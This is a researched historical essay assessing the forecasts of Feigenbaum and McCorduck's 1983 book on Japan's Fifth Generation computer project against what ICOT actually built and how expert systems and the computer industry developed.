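# Feigenbaum and McCorduck's "The Fifth Generation" (1983): its forecasts and what happened

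## The book and what it forecast

*The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World* is a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer. It describes the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year Japanese government programme to build computers that would reason over stored knowledge. By the usual count, the first four generations of computers ran on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very densely packed chips. Feigenbaum and McCorduck expected the project to give Japan the lead in the world's information business, and they urged the United States to mount its own effort. Feigenbaum told Nilsson (2007), in *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum*, that the book reached about 500,000 copies, including authorised and unauthorised translations.

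### The authors and their interests

Feigenbaum took his doctorate under Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI) research. In 1965 he and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg gathered a team at Stanford to write Dendral, a program that inferred the structure of organic molecules from mass spectrometer readings. Earlier AI researchers had worked mostly on general methods of reasoning. McCorduck (2019) recalls in *This Could Be Important* that Dendral reasoned well enough, but that its success came from the detailed chemistry the team had written into it. Feigenbaum generalized this into what he called the knowledge principle, which holds that specific knowledge is the main source of intelligence in both people and machines, and that with enough of it even a simple method of inference will do. The next program, Mycin, recommended antibiotics for infections. It often did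 this better than Stanford's own specialists, but doctors had no practical way to use it at work.

Feigenbaum also had a business interest in the forecast that knowledge-based programs would take over computing. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, pointed out in a very hostile review of the book in The New York Review of Books that Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies selling AI software. The IEEE Computer Society's *Edward A. Feigenbaum* names them as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. Johnson's *Thinking About Thinking* (1984) describes a visit to the American AI convention, where both companies were showing some of the field's first commercial products.

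Feigenbaum had close ties to Japan. His wife, Penny Nii, was born there and worked with him on expert systems, and he told Nilsson that he saw the Fifth Generation plan early through his Japanese contacts. McCorduck toured Japanese companies with the couple in the summer of 1982 and found that their hosts treated them as "demigods". By her account, the planners had built the project on Feigenbaum's knowledge principle, so he was judging a project based on his own idea. Weizenbaum complained that readers might conclude the whole programme had come out of visits to Feigenbaum's laboratory. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), John McCarthy, a Stanford colleague and another founder of AI, instead called the project the brainchild of Kazuhiro Fuchi, a researcher at a Japanese government laboratory.

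McCorduck had been Feigenbaum's assistant at Stanford in the 1960s and had since written *Machines Who Think*, a history of AI. For the new book, she questioned him and did the writing. On 19 January 1982, three months before the project's institute opened, McCorduck (1982) was already writing about a sale, in *Selling concept of "Fifth Generation" book to publishers*. She and Feigenbaum were therefore judging a plan, with almost no results to go on. Feigenbaum told Nilsson that he wanted the book to reach the senators, representatives and officials who would have to fund AI, as well as a wide audience in industry.

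### The Japanese plan

Japanese manufacturers had by then overtaken Western rivals in one industry after another. Schlossstein (1983), in *Fifth Generation (Book Review)*, reported that Japan led the world in cars and steel, made more than half of all television sets and dominated the market for 64K memory chips. But many people, including Japanese people, thought this success relied too heavily on imported science, and McCarthy saw the project as one attempt to break the habit of copying.

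The fullest account of the plan in Feigenbaum and McCorduck's own words is *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), a magazine adaptation of the book that ran in *Creative Computing* in August 1984. The online copy has scanning errors, so its wording may differ in places from the book's. They write that in October 1981 the Japanese government announced it would spend about $450 million over ten years, and that it expected the participating companies to match that sum or perhaps double it. In 2007 Feigenbaum remembered the total as about $1 billion, which is consistent with these figures. The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology, or ICOT, opened in Tokyo on 14 April 1982 to run the project, and Fuchi gave up his government post to direct it. Eight electronics companies and two national laboratories lent him researchers for three years at a time, and he insisted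 that they all be under thirty-five.

When Feigenbaum and McCorduck visited that August, they found forty people at long tables, sharing a handful of small computers and four terminals connected to a larger machine elsewhere. A minority of the staff expected the project to become an international embarrassment. At Hitachi, McCorduck heard that the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), the project's sponsor, had made the firm join. She recalled in 2019 that the whole project had seemed to her "terribly fragile", but the book's forecasts reflected little of that unease.

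### How the machines would reason

The project's planners wanted to build what they called a knowledge information processing system, or KIPS. They modeled it on the expert system, a program like Dendral or Mycin that solves problems in one field by applying knowledge taken from human experts. Such a program has a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules, and an inference procedure, which finds the rules relevant to a question and applies them.

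ICOT chose to do this with logic programming. In ordinary programming the programmer writes out each step for the computer to take. In logic programming the programmer states facts and rules, and the computer works out the steps. Alain Colmerauer in Marseille and Robert Kowalski in London had invented the approach, and its best-known language is Prolog. Here is a complete Prolog program with two facts and a rule:

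```
supplies(pump_a, boiler_b).
failed(pump_a).
shut_down(X) :- supplies(Y, X), failed(Y).
```

The facts are that pump A supplies boiler B and that pump A has failed. The rule is to shut down X if some Y supplies X and that Y has failed. In the rule, `:-` means "if", and X and Y are blanks for the computer to fill. Suppose an operator now asks what to shut down.

1. The computer matches the question to the conclusion of the rule. It now needs a Y that supplies X and has failed.
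2. It matches "Y supplies X" to the fact about supply, which fills in pump A for Y and boiler B for X.
3. What remains is "pump A has failed". That matches the other fact, and the answer is boiler B.

Each match counts as one logical inference, so this answer takes three. Matching a fact counts too, because Prolog treats a fact as a rule without conditions. The project's engineers measured speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. Thornburg (1983), in a column for home computer users also titled *The Fifth Generation*, put an Apple II at perhaps 100 LIPS and the big computers of the day at no more than 100,000. At 100 LIPS, the boiler question takes three hundredths of a second. But a useful knowledge base holds hundreds or thousands of rules, most of them irrelevant to any given question, and the program has to search for the ones that apply. This is why the Japanese were interested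 in many processors working at once and in speeds of up to a billion LIPS.

Speed does not supply the rules, however. Somebody has to know that a boiler without its pump must be taken off line, and somebody has to write that down. This is the job of knowledge engineering, which Pankuch (1984) describes in *The Fifth Generation*. The engineer first persuades a specialist to give up a lot of time, and the two work through a substantial problem. The specialist tends to begin with the textbook solution, but a program based on it works badly. So the engineer watches what the specialist actually does with the data, including when the specialist follows the textbook and when they ignore it.

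The work was slow. *Blast from the past*, by the blogger rbielak, transcribes an April 1983 article by Edward Edelson of New York's *Daily News* that gives the rate as one rule per hour of interviewing. At that rate, one engineer would need about half a working year to produce a thousand rules, before any corrections. One expert estimated that the United States had 50 to 100 such engineers. Feigenbaum wanted computers to take over the interviewing but admitted that this was many years away. The value of the planned Japanese machines depended on the knowledge they held, but Edelson noted that the planners had not made automating the interviews a goal.

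### The argument

Feigenbaum and McCorduck based their argument about the balance of power between nations on the knowledge principle, which holds that programs become useful when they contain what experts know. Some programs already matched or beat the people who had instructed them, but researchers built each one by hand, so Feigenbaum and McCorduck compared them to the cars of 1890. The Japanese planned to mass-produce these programs, as Ransom Olds and Henry Ford had done with cars, and to sell the supporting infrastructure, the equivalent of roads and petrol stations.

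Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued that national wealth, which had once come from land, labour and capital, would in future "depend upon information, knowledge, and intelligence". They drew on the sociologist Daniel Bell's account of a "postindustrial society" and on employment figures. Feeding the country took nearly 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and 3 per cent by the 1980s. Labour economists expected factory work to shrink in the same way within fifty years, from 25 per cent of the workforce to 4 or 5. Most people in rich countries already worked with knowledge in some form. Feigenbaum and McCorduck said the KIPS was designed to raise these workers' output "by orders of magnitude", which would lift the whole economy. It would also improve ordinary manufactured goods, because much more knowledge would go into their design. They concluded that the first country to have such machines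 would lead in trade and, if it came to that, in war.

Several readers accepted some of the book's forecasts and rejected others. McCarthy had little doubt that ICOT would build parallel machines for logic programming, which he considered straightforward engineering. He doubted that ten years would be enough to make the intelligent use of knowledge central to computing. Some of the goals, such as common sense, needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he asked at ICOT who was working on common sense, he was told that no one was. Jacob Schwartz, a computer scientist at New York University, told the *Daily News* that AI would arrive "over the next couple of centuries". Yet in Edelson's article, Schwartz agrees with Feigenbaum that the dominant supercomputers would probably be Japanese unless Americans got organised.

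The weakest step, to my eye at least a reader's first target, is the one from having the machines first to staying ahead.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck's own comparison with cars counts against the idea that only one side could survive the contest with Japan over computers. In their account, German engineers built the first cars, Ford mass-produced them, and the story ends with the Honda Civic. A country can also grow rich by using machines bought from abroad. Many people still believed that only one side could survive. Birss's *Computers that think in Japanese?* quotes the British computer maker Clive Sinclair, who endorsed the book by saying, "If we lose, we are out of the game." McCarthy disliked this kind of talk and called it apocalyptic.

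### The forecasts

Five claims are definite enough to check against what happened.

- The project would produce computers "for the 1990s and beyond" that converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, and "learn, associate, make inferences, make decisions". This is how Feigenbaum and McCorduck describe the goal that the Japanese government announced in 1981.
- "Knowledge engineering will dominate computing by the 1990s." The words are McCarthy's summary of one of the book's two main points, so the authors may have put it less baldly. Feigenbaum told the *Daily News* much the same, without a date.
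- Success, "even partial", "will vault them into a position of distant leadership" in the world's information business. Feigenbaum and McCorduck attach no year to this, but the project's ten years would run out in 1992.
- The technology will give the Japanese "unequivocal advantage over the rest of the world", and "perhaps by the middle of the next decade", meaning the mid-1990s. This too is from the magazine adaptation.
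- The United States is two to three years ahead in the necessary technology, and "we are squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day". The quotation appears in The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race*, a review from August 1983. Taken literally, it means that the lead would be gone by 1985 or 1986.

The list mixes Japanese plans with the authors' predictions. The Japanese announcement described what the machines would be able to do and promised benefits for farming, fishing, services and an ageing population. The claims about leadership, advantage and the vanishing American lead are Feigenbaum and McCorduck's own, and so is the forecast about knowledge engineering if McCarthy summarised it fairly. But they also wrote in their own voice that "those machines are going to be intelligent" and called the planners' optimism "justified", so it seems fair to hold them to the technical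 forecast too, if a little less strictly.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck hedged their forecasts. They called the project a "visionary national gamble", though one with better odds than it seemed to have, and wrote that nobody could imagine the full consequences of reasoning machines. They qualified the mid-1990s date with "perhaps". In Schlossstein's account, they also argued that the project would yield enormous spin-offs for telecommunications, robotics and defence even if it failed. This makes their warning very hard to refute, since almost any ten-year research programme yields something. But they also forecast that "even partial" success would give Japan the lead, which is easier to refute. They would be wrong if ICOT met only some of its goals and Japan did not take the lead.

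## Whether Japan built the machines

By 1992 ICOT had parallel machines that ran logic programs at about the speed its planners had promised in 1981, but it had nothing that could hold a spoken conversation, translate documents or give expert advice on the scale the planners had described.

### The targets

The planners wanted a prototype with 1,000 processors that could run at 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). Koichi Furukawa, who had worked on the project, restated that goal in *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993), a magazine published by JIPDEC, the centre that had done MITI's preliminary study. US officials learned of the targets for applications through the American computer press. In January 1983 the Intelligence Community Staff, a US government office, asked three intelligence agencies what a successful Japanese machine would mean for them. Its memo, *Supercomputers*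 (1983), included charts of the plan.

| Target | What ICOT had, 1992 to 1994 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 processors in one machine | 512 in the largest machine |
| 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | About 150 million LIPS |
| Find an item within several seconds in a knowledge base of 100 to 1,000 gigabytes | Kappa, a parallel database system of unstated capacity |
| Translate among several languages, with 100,000 words and 90 per cent accuracy, at 30 per cent or less of the cost of human translators | Research on language, but no such translation system |
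| Give expert advice using at least 10,000 rules about at least 5,000 objects | Demonstration programs, including one for legal reasoning |
| Take questions for those advice systems in ordinary language and speech, with at least 5,000 words | An experimental program for understanding language, but no speech system |

Feigenbaum himself, writing with Shrobe in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993), reported a speed of 150 million LIPS. They placed it within the planned range, though it is close to the bottom. An ICOT fact sheet, *What is PIM?*, gives a higher figure, about 250 million LIPS, for a full set of 512 processors running a simple program that joins two lists. Both figures meet the planned minimum.

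The target was easier to reach than it had looked, however. The charts in the American memo equate one inference with 100 to 1,000 ordinary machine instructions, so 100 million LIPS would have meant at least 10 billion instructions per second. The fact sheet equates 250 million inferences with 3.6 billion instructions, or about 14 each. The comparison is rough because instructions differ from one machine to another, but ICOT seems to have hit the target mostly by using far fewer instructions for each inference, and with less raw computing power than the planners had assumed. That is good engineering, but it also makes the LIPS figure a poor guide to the machine's overall power.

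ICOT did much worse on language and expert advice. Fuchi (1987), in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, told a translation conference that the project was proposing basic technologies for future systems, including translation. This was far short of the working translator in the charts, which handles everything from text editing to printing. ICOT did write a language-understanding program called DUALS. The applications Furukawa picked out at the end, as reproduced in Kahaner (1993), *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, were computer-aided design, theorem proving, genetics, natural language and law, but not speech.

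The legal program, Helic-II, used stored past cases and rules to predict the possible judgments in a new case. Uchida, one of ICOT's leaders, wrote in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (1994) that the ultimate goal of this research was "still very far away". The charts also include semi-automated knowledge acquisition among the ten-year targets, so Edelson seems to have been wrong to write in the *Daily News* that the planners had no such goal. Helic-II still depended on people to supply its rules, and Uchida wanted legal experts to help add more.

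### Money and staff

Feigenbaum and McCorduck had written that the Japanese government would spend about $450 million and that it expected companies at least to match this. In *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, Ishikawa (1993) put the actual total at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, a conversion at 130 yen to the dollar. At the 215 yen that Furukawa used for the early years, $450 million was about ¥97 billion. Measured in yen, the government spent a little over half of what they had forecast. The dollar figures are close mostly because the yen had risen.

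Furukawa's yearly figures start at ¥400 million in 1982 and peak at ¥7.2 billion in 1991. MITI paid the full amount and added an eleventh year so that ICOT could evaluate and improve the prototype. The budget includes no matching money from industry, although the companies lent staff and may have spent additional money of their own.

Ishikawa counted around 100 young engineers, which fits Uchida's figure of 90 ICOT staff in the tenth year. Michard (1992) gave about 200, including some foreign visitors. None of these figures includes the people at the member companies and software houses who did contract work for ICOT. Uchida put their number at 500. By April 1993 ICOT had 40 staff of its own, and the contracted group had shrunk to 50, who now worked at ICOT too.

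### The sequential machines

ICOT began with Prolog on a single processor. Its first computer, the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), was a workstation designed for Prolog, with an operating system written in an extended form of the language. The engineers aimed to match the fastest logic programming system of the day, which ran on a large DEC computer. They exceeded this target, reaching about 35,000 LIPS, and produced about 100 of the machines as research tools. The second version, PSI-II, ran at 330,000 LIPS in a cabinet one-sixth the size. Furukawa credited most of the gain to an improved design and a better compiler (the program that turns Prolog into machine instructions).

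Ordinary progress in chips was already making parts of the plan seem outdated. The charts specify a personal workstation with 0.5 to 5 megabytes of memory, but PSI-II had 320 megabytes.

### From Prolog to KL1

The parallel machines needed a different language because Prolog had no way to describe several processes running at once. Furukawa called this a "serious problem". The limitation comes from how Prolog searches. In a variation on the boiler program, pump A supplies boiler B, pump C supplies boiler D, and only pump C has failed. An operator asks what to shut down.

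1. Prolog tries the first supply fact, which gives pump A and boiler B.
2. It looks for a fact that pump A has failed and finds none.
3. It goes back, erases pump A and boiler B, and tries the second supply fact.
4. Pump C has failed, so the answer is boiler D.

Prolog goes back automatically, without the programmer having written any instructions for it. This is very useful for reasoning, where the first idea is often wrong, but it is awkward on a parallel machine. One processor may have passed "pump A" to ten others before the search goes back, and all ten then have to undo whatever they did with it.

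In KL1, a rule can carry a test called a guard. The computer checks the guards of the rules that might apply, commits to one rule whose guard succeeds, and discards the others for good. A value is therefore final as soon as a processor produces it, and other processors can use it safely. If a processor needs a value that has not arrived, it waits. But if the programmer copies the two supply facts into KL1 without guards that tell them apart, the computer may commit to pump A, find that it is working, and fail, so boiler D stays on. To avoid this, the programmer has to write out the search, for example by telling the computer to test each pump in a list.

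The idea of committing to one rule came from abroad. Keith Clark and Steve Gregory in London had used it in their Relational Language, and Ehud Shapiro in Israel had used it in Concurrent Prolog. Kazunori Ueda designed a simpler language related to both, called Guarded Horn Clauses, and ICOT made it the core of KL1. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history of the language, suggests that the "kernel" in KL1's full name, Kernel Language 1, reflected a hope of restoring Prolog's search later. ICOT never restored it during the project.

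Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, explains that KL1 moved so far from Prolog because it had to express parallel programs of every kind, including a full operating system for the parallel machine. Automatic search is of little use in an operating system, which cannot undo actions such as printing a page. KL1 only just stayed within logic programming, which ICOT had adopted as what Ueda calls its "central working hypothesis". Even Wolfgang Bibel, a German researcher who admired the project, conceded in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel 1992) that KL1 was not really a logical language in pure form.

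Carl Hewitt makes a harsher criticism in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), arguing that ICOT misjudged the importance of letting processes send messages to each other directly. Hewitt co-invented the Actor Model, which works that way, so he was defending his own approach. But ICOT did start with Prolog and then had to develop concurrent languages to handle parallel work.

### The parallel machines

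ICOT built five models of the parallel inference machine (PIM). The online IPSJ Computer Museum lists the two largest as PIM/p, with 512 processors, and PIM/m, with 256. All five ran KL1, but they used different processors and connected them differently so that engineers could compare designs. The operating system, PIMOS, had about 133,000 lines of KL1, by Bibel's count.

The value of a 256-processor machine depends on how close it comes to running 256 times as fast as one processor. Many programs fall far short because the processors spend time waiting for each other. The best evidence that the PIM came close is a theorem prover called MGTP. Theorem proving is a hard test because nobody can predict which lines of reasoning will branch out and which will stop, so the program has to divide the work among processors as it runs. Uchida reported that MGTP's speed rose almost in proportion to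 the number of processors. MGTP also proved some open problems in the algebra of quasigroups. Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, wrote that a 256-processor PIM solved one of these in three hours, where a single processor of the same power would have needed a month. His comparison assumes that almost no speed was lost, since three hours times 256 is 32 days.

MGTP also shows that ICOT still wrote programs that search after giving up automatic search. These programs took work to write, but they ran very well.

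### Why the computer makers lost interest

Feigenbaum had good reason to want the project to succeed. He and Shrobe called the KL1 system excellent in their evaluation, but they also reported that ICOT's applications existed "in demonstration form only" and that the Japanese computer makers had become disenchanted. They gave two causes: customers never got a stream of applications they found effective, and ICOT had relied on a language outside the mainstream.

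Uchida counted about 20 parallel applications in the final stage, some of them for practical jobs such as scheduling and chip design. Researchers had little time to write them because they had to wait for KL1 and the machines. Bibel reckoned that they wrote all the KL1 software in about two and a half years. Shapiro (1992) thought the bigger problem was that they wrote the applications in an "artificial setup". In his view, applications should come from people who need them, working where they need them. According to Uchida, a committee that MITI set up to assess the results rated them highly as academic work but thought them too far from the market for companies to sell within a few years.

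The programming language, KL1, made things worse. All the major software was written in it and ran only on ICOT's machines, so a customer who wanted any of it would have had to buy an unfamiliar computer and give up existing programs. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, warned that people who built AI applications in the usual languages would think programming in KL1 "near to impossible". He was sure they were wrong, but asked ICOT to write proper documentation and show that outsiders could repeat its results.

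Some of the manufacturers, such as Hitachi, may have joined only under pressure from MITI. *Report on FGCS Project*, another of the 1992 evaluations, notes the lack of support from manufacturers but leaves open whether ICOT tried hard enough to win it.

Many observers added a third cause, that ordinary processors had overtaken ICOT's special ones. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, wrote that foreign researchers usually named the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the project's main failure. That criticism is hard to dispute for the sequential machines. Clark pointed out in June 1992 that, with the latest Prolog compilers, $5,000 workstations performed comparably to the PSI and also ran all the standard Unix software.

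Each processor in ICOT's parallel machine, the PIM, managed 300,000 to 600,000 LIPS. In November 1993 ICOT released a version of KL1 for ordinary Unix computers, and Uchida reported 2 million LIPS on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on a DEC one, between three and twelve times as fast per processor. Some of the gap is due to the PIM's age, since by Furukawa's figures the speed of ICOT's own processors doubled about every eighteen months. The workstation version also ran on one processor, so it did not have to coordinate with others. Even at twice its speed, a PIM processor would have been slower than either workstation.

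Ordinary processors had overtaken ICOT's by late 1993 at the latest, but the comparison between whole machines is less clear. About 40 of the DEC processors would in theory have equalled 150 million LIPS, but they would have had to work together, and Uchida wrote that the parallel computers then on sale were smaller than the PIMs. Clark had asked ICOT to compare the PIM with a standard multiprocessor running KL1. Without that test, nobody could say how much the special hardware helped.

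Bibel recognized that special-purpose machines kept falling behind because general-purpose chips improved while engineers were building them. He still expected special-purpose machines to win eventually. ICOT spent its last two years, 1993 to 1995, moving its software to Unix.

### The evaluators of June 1992

Most of the outside verdicts come from a workshop that ICOT held in Tokyo as the project's ten years ended. Uchida and Fuchi say in their *Preface* that they asked overseas researchers who had collaborated with ICOT for their views. Bibel had known the project's leaders since 1979 and admitted that readers might consider him biased. Tick had worked at ICOT for a year on an American grant. Philip Treleaven, a British adviser to governments on research policy, had also worked there briefly. Clark and Shapiro had helped invent the kind of language KL1 belonged to.

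Shapiro compared the occasion to psychological warfare. In his account, the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and urge the two MITI officials present to extend ICOT's life.

The praise for the project should therefore be discounted somewhat. Bibel called it an outstanding success and said that logic had sped up the writing of software "by orders of magnitude", but he had no measured comparison. He also thought ICOT had met all its core milestones and dropped only some less central topics. That is fair only if speech and translation were less central, but they were prominent in the goals that Feigenbaum and McCorduck reported in 1983. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, credited ICOT with a major boost to Japanese software and described the plan as a road map that was still relevant. He considered putting the plan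 together more valuable than the ten years of building that followed.

The admissions of these friends of the project deserve more weight. Bibel put its economic impact so far at "probably close to zero", though he thought it too early to judge basic research that way. Shapiro believed that ICOT had reached its technological goals, but he said its applications had shown only that logic programming was practical, not that it was better than the alternatives. He and others had hoped that by 1992 its superiority would be proven beyond doubt and commercial products would be well on the way.

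Later specialists have judged the research favorably. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* credits the project with many results in parallel machines, databases and theorem proving, and with training people in these fields. The project's languages also have successors, including a concurrent logic language intended for AI that Shapiro presents in *GLP* (2026).

### The sceptics of 1983

McCarthy's forecasts in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* held up very well. He expected the parallel machines to succeed, and they did. He did not expect ICOT to achieve common sense in the time set, partly because he thought the subject unsuited to engineers on three-year loans from computer companies. "No-one" became too strong a description of the effort, because by the end ICOT had done research on nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a program can withdraw a conclusion when new facts arrive. McCarthy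 had helped to found that field as a route to common sense. But the systems ICOT showed in 1992 worked on narrow subjects such as protein sequences and criminal law, using knowledge that people had prepared for them.

Weizenbaum predicted in The New York Review of Books that the Japanese would build "some remarkable hardware" but "nothing radically in advance of American designs". He was mostly right. By 1992 a $5,000 workstation could match the PSI, and the individual processors in ICOT's parallel machines soon fell behind American ones. The main evidence against him is the PIM as a complete system, which Uchida still considered the most powerful parallel system for knowledge processing in 1994, although his team was then moving its programs to other machines.

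## Whether knowledge-based machines took over and Japan led

Feigenbaum and McCorduck forecast that knowledge engineering would dominate computing by the 1990s and that the project would put Japan far ahead in the world's information business. Neither happened. The forecast about Japan was the stronger claim, because they wrote that "even partial" success would be enough. ICOT's failures with speech and translation would have left the claim untested if it had required complete success, but ICOT's parallel machines worked and Japan still did not take the lead.

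By 1992 Japan also had knowledge-based programs in use in industry, and much of the evidence for this comes from Feigenbaum himself. This counts against a possible defense of the book, that Japan's lead was supposed to come from such programs and not from fast hardware.

### The JTEC panel

Feigenbaum chaired a study for the Japanese Technology Evaluation Center (JTEC), a group at Loyola College in Maryland that assessed Japanese technology for the US government. The National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency paid for it. The resulting report, *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues, 1993), was based on visits to 19 Japanese sites in March 1992 and on other contacts before and after. JTEC sent the draft to the Japanese hosts for review and published the final version in May 1993.

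Feigenbaum summarised the results at a scientific meeting in San Francisco the following February. *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S.*, from the Stanford University News Service, gives his comparison of the two countries.

| Area of expert-system work | Which country was ahead |
|---|---|
| Basic research | The United States, in both quality and quantity |
| Applied research and development | Japan in quality, with about the same quantity |
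| Systems in use | About equal in quality, and in quantity relative to GDP, but growing faster in Japan |
| Integration with other software | Japan |
| Use in consumer products | Japan |
| Support for developing new systems | Japan |

Japan had a smaller economy, so an equal number of systems relative to GDP meant fewer in total. Feigenbaum still worried about the trend, saying the Japanese were "good and getting better" while the United States was "good but getting worse". He attributed part of the difference to suppliers. Hitachi and Fujitsu sold expert-system software and helped customers use it, whereas the large American computer makers offered little and left most of the work to small software companies.

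His best example was Sekisui Heim, which makes modular houses. The company heard about expert systems in 1984, bought a majority stake in a small AI firm, and invested about $3.5 million in using the technology to make its manufacturing more efficient. It estimated it was saving about $8 million a year. At that rate, it would recover the $3.5 million in a little over five months, or in less than two years if the actual savings were only a quarter of the estimate.

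The $3.5 million does not seem to include the stake in the AI firm, and Stanford's account gives no running costs. Feigenbaum also chose the case to show how well the Japanese were doing, so it cannot represent the average company. Still, expert systems clearly could pay, and a Japanese manufacturer had found this out early. Sekisui got a very good return on a modest investment, but Feigenbaum and McCorduck had promised that the new machines would raise the output of knowledge workers "by orders of magnitude".

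### Whether ICOT helped

ICOT probably contributed very little to any of this. Sekisui started in 1984, when ICOT was two years old and still working on its first computers. Outside companies could not easily use ICOT's later software. ICOT does not appear in Stanford's account of Feigenbaum's talk, and McCorduck, summarising Feigenbaum's evaluation with Shrobe, writes that the project did little to advance knowledge-based systems.

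Hitachi is weak evidence of the project's influence. It was one of the two suppliers Feigenbaum praised, but in 1982 its managers had told him and McCorduck that they were "followers of IBM" and would take up AI willingly only when IBM did. IBM had its own expert-systems programme by the late 1980s, so Hitachi may have been following IBM.

ICOT may have helped indirectly. Japanese scientists told Feigenbaum and Shrobe that some of their best young researchers had entered AI and computer design because ICOT existed. Some of those researchers presumably went on to build systems for industry, though nobody seems to have counted how many.

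### Feigenbaum as judge

Feigenbaum was judging the technology he had spent his career promoting, in a country he had said would excel at it. He also had close ties to the panel. Of its seven authors, Penny Nii was his wife, Robert Engelmore worked at Stanford, and Peter Friedland had written his doctoral thesis on a project in Feigenbaum's laboratory. Shrobe co-wrote the ICOT evaluation with Feigenbaum.

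Feigenbaum had money at stake in the 1980s as well. In *Edward Feigenbaum's Personal Comments on the Collection*, a set of notes on his own papers, he describes a conflict-of-interest form he filled in for the Defense Department in 1986. Besides the two AI companies he had co-founded, it listed Sperry, a large computer maker where he was a director, and Sequent, a computer company he advised and held stock in.

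The panel's praise for Japanese applications therefore calls for some skepticism, as does Feigenbaum's warning that America was slipping. His admissions are more reliable, because he had as strong a motive as anyone to find Japan far ahead in 1992. He reported at most that Japan had reached parity in applications and led in some areas. He found that the United States still led in basic research, nine years after he and McCorduck had warned that it was squandering its lead.

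### What became of expert systems

Businesses and governments around the world were routinely using thousands of expert systems by early 1994. This was an achievement, and more than many sceptics of AI had expected. But expert systems were still a small part of computing, and most programmers never did any knowledge engineering.

John McCarthy's review in Reason (1983) was more accurate. He agreed expert systems were starting to produce results that companies would pay for, and he expected knowledge engineering to become more important, but doubted it would take over within ten years. He also observed that publicity for AI ran in cycles of about seven years, each ending when editors suddenly got tired of it.

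The companies that sold expert systems did badly. In the Computer History Museum interview, Feigenbaum told Nilsson why he thought his own two companies had failed. Teknowledge started with about 20 founders, many of them from his laboratory. Its chief executive was good at raising money but not at building a company, and Teknowledge spent too much on the wrong things. IntelliCorp had an excellent group that solved problems for customers, but its managers believed the money was in products, so they cut back on that work and put resources into software packages that did not sell.

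Customers' research groups used the packages to learn how to build an expert system, then rewrote it in an ordinary programming language. Their computing departments often insisted on this because they wanted to get rid of Lisp, the language most American AI researchers used. Cheap personal computers also hurt the suppliers. At DuPont, a chemist showed that employees could write their own small systems on PCs, without a knowledge engineer or a $10,000 software package. A third company, run by the AI pioneer Peter Hart, also failed, although Feigenbaum thought it had a superb product and could not have been better run, so bad management cannot be the whole explanation.

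The rewriting makes the technology's influence hard to measure. A rule taken from a specialist in 1986 might have kept working for years inside an ordinary business program that nobody called an expert system. This counts in favour of expert systems, but the forecast was still wrong, because knowledge engineering had become one technique among many and its practitioners had lost most of their separate industry.

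### Who led in the 1990s

American companies led the parts of the information business that grew fastest. Most personal computers ran Microsoft's software on Intel's processors. Even ICOT eventually moved its software to American workstations. Japan remained very strong in electronics, but "the world's information business" covered much more than that, and Japan was not close to leading in software or computer networks.

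The router, which passes data between networks, was one of the most valuable American products, and it came from near Feigenbaum's work. His laboratory ran its programs at SUMEX, a Stanford computing facility whose staff also worked on networks. Feigenbaum told Nilsson that historians credit one of them, Bill Yeager, with inventing the router. By Feigenbaum's account, Cisco's founders took the idea from Stanford and built their company on it. Expert systems had no part in this. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right that information technology would make countries rich, but wrong about which kind would do it.

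### What the project was for

Some later writers think it is unfair to judge the project by whether Japan took the lead. In *Japan's technology policy*, Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue that the government was paying for basic research to benefit the international community, and that industrial competitiveness was never the goal. They assess the project's influence on academic research, its benefits to other countries, and whether it overcame companies' tendency to underinvest in advanced research because much of the benefit goes to others. They conclude that it met its main objective, and credit it with starting research that continued without government money, which they consider unusual.

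Colin Garvey goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation* (2019), describing the project as the first large national AI programme free of both military influence and the profit motive. It planned no commercial products, but American computer experts presented it as an economic threat, and governments across the developed world believed them. On this view, people remember the project as a failure largely because they judge it by an aim its critics gave it. In *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (2020), Garvey blames the 1981 announcement for setting off an international race that lasted more than a decade.

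Others still describe the aim as competitive. Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, written for a University of Tokyo institute, calls the project an effort by MITI to overtake the American computer industry. A history in the magazine *Tokyo Weekender* says the government wanted to break IBM's hold on the world market.

The planning documents that Feigenbaum and McCorduck quoted support parts of both accounts. According to the documents, the work would foster creative technology for Japan's own computer industry and "provide our country with bargaining power", and by investing in such fields "we also fulfill our duty as an economic power". This makes it hard to accept that competitiveness was never a goal. The documents also predate the results, whereas Nakamura and Shibuya were defending a project already criticised for producing nothing to sell. But bargaining power is much less than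 domination, and a country can want it just to have something to trade for foreign technology. It was Feigenbaum and McCorduck who interpreted the phrase as leverage over "all kinds of industries" and called the project "an exquisite piece of economic strategy".

The way the project handled its results mostly supports Garvey. Tokyo Weekender counts 100 software packages that the project released free over the internet, along with 2,371 technical reports and memoranda. It also counts 382 patents, which suggest some commercial intent. The government's yearly spending on the project never exceeded 1 per cent of what Japan's electronics industry spent on research, which would be a very small budget for an attempt to take over the world's computer business.

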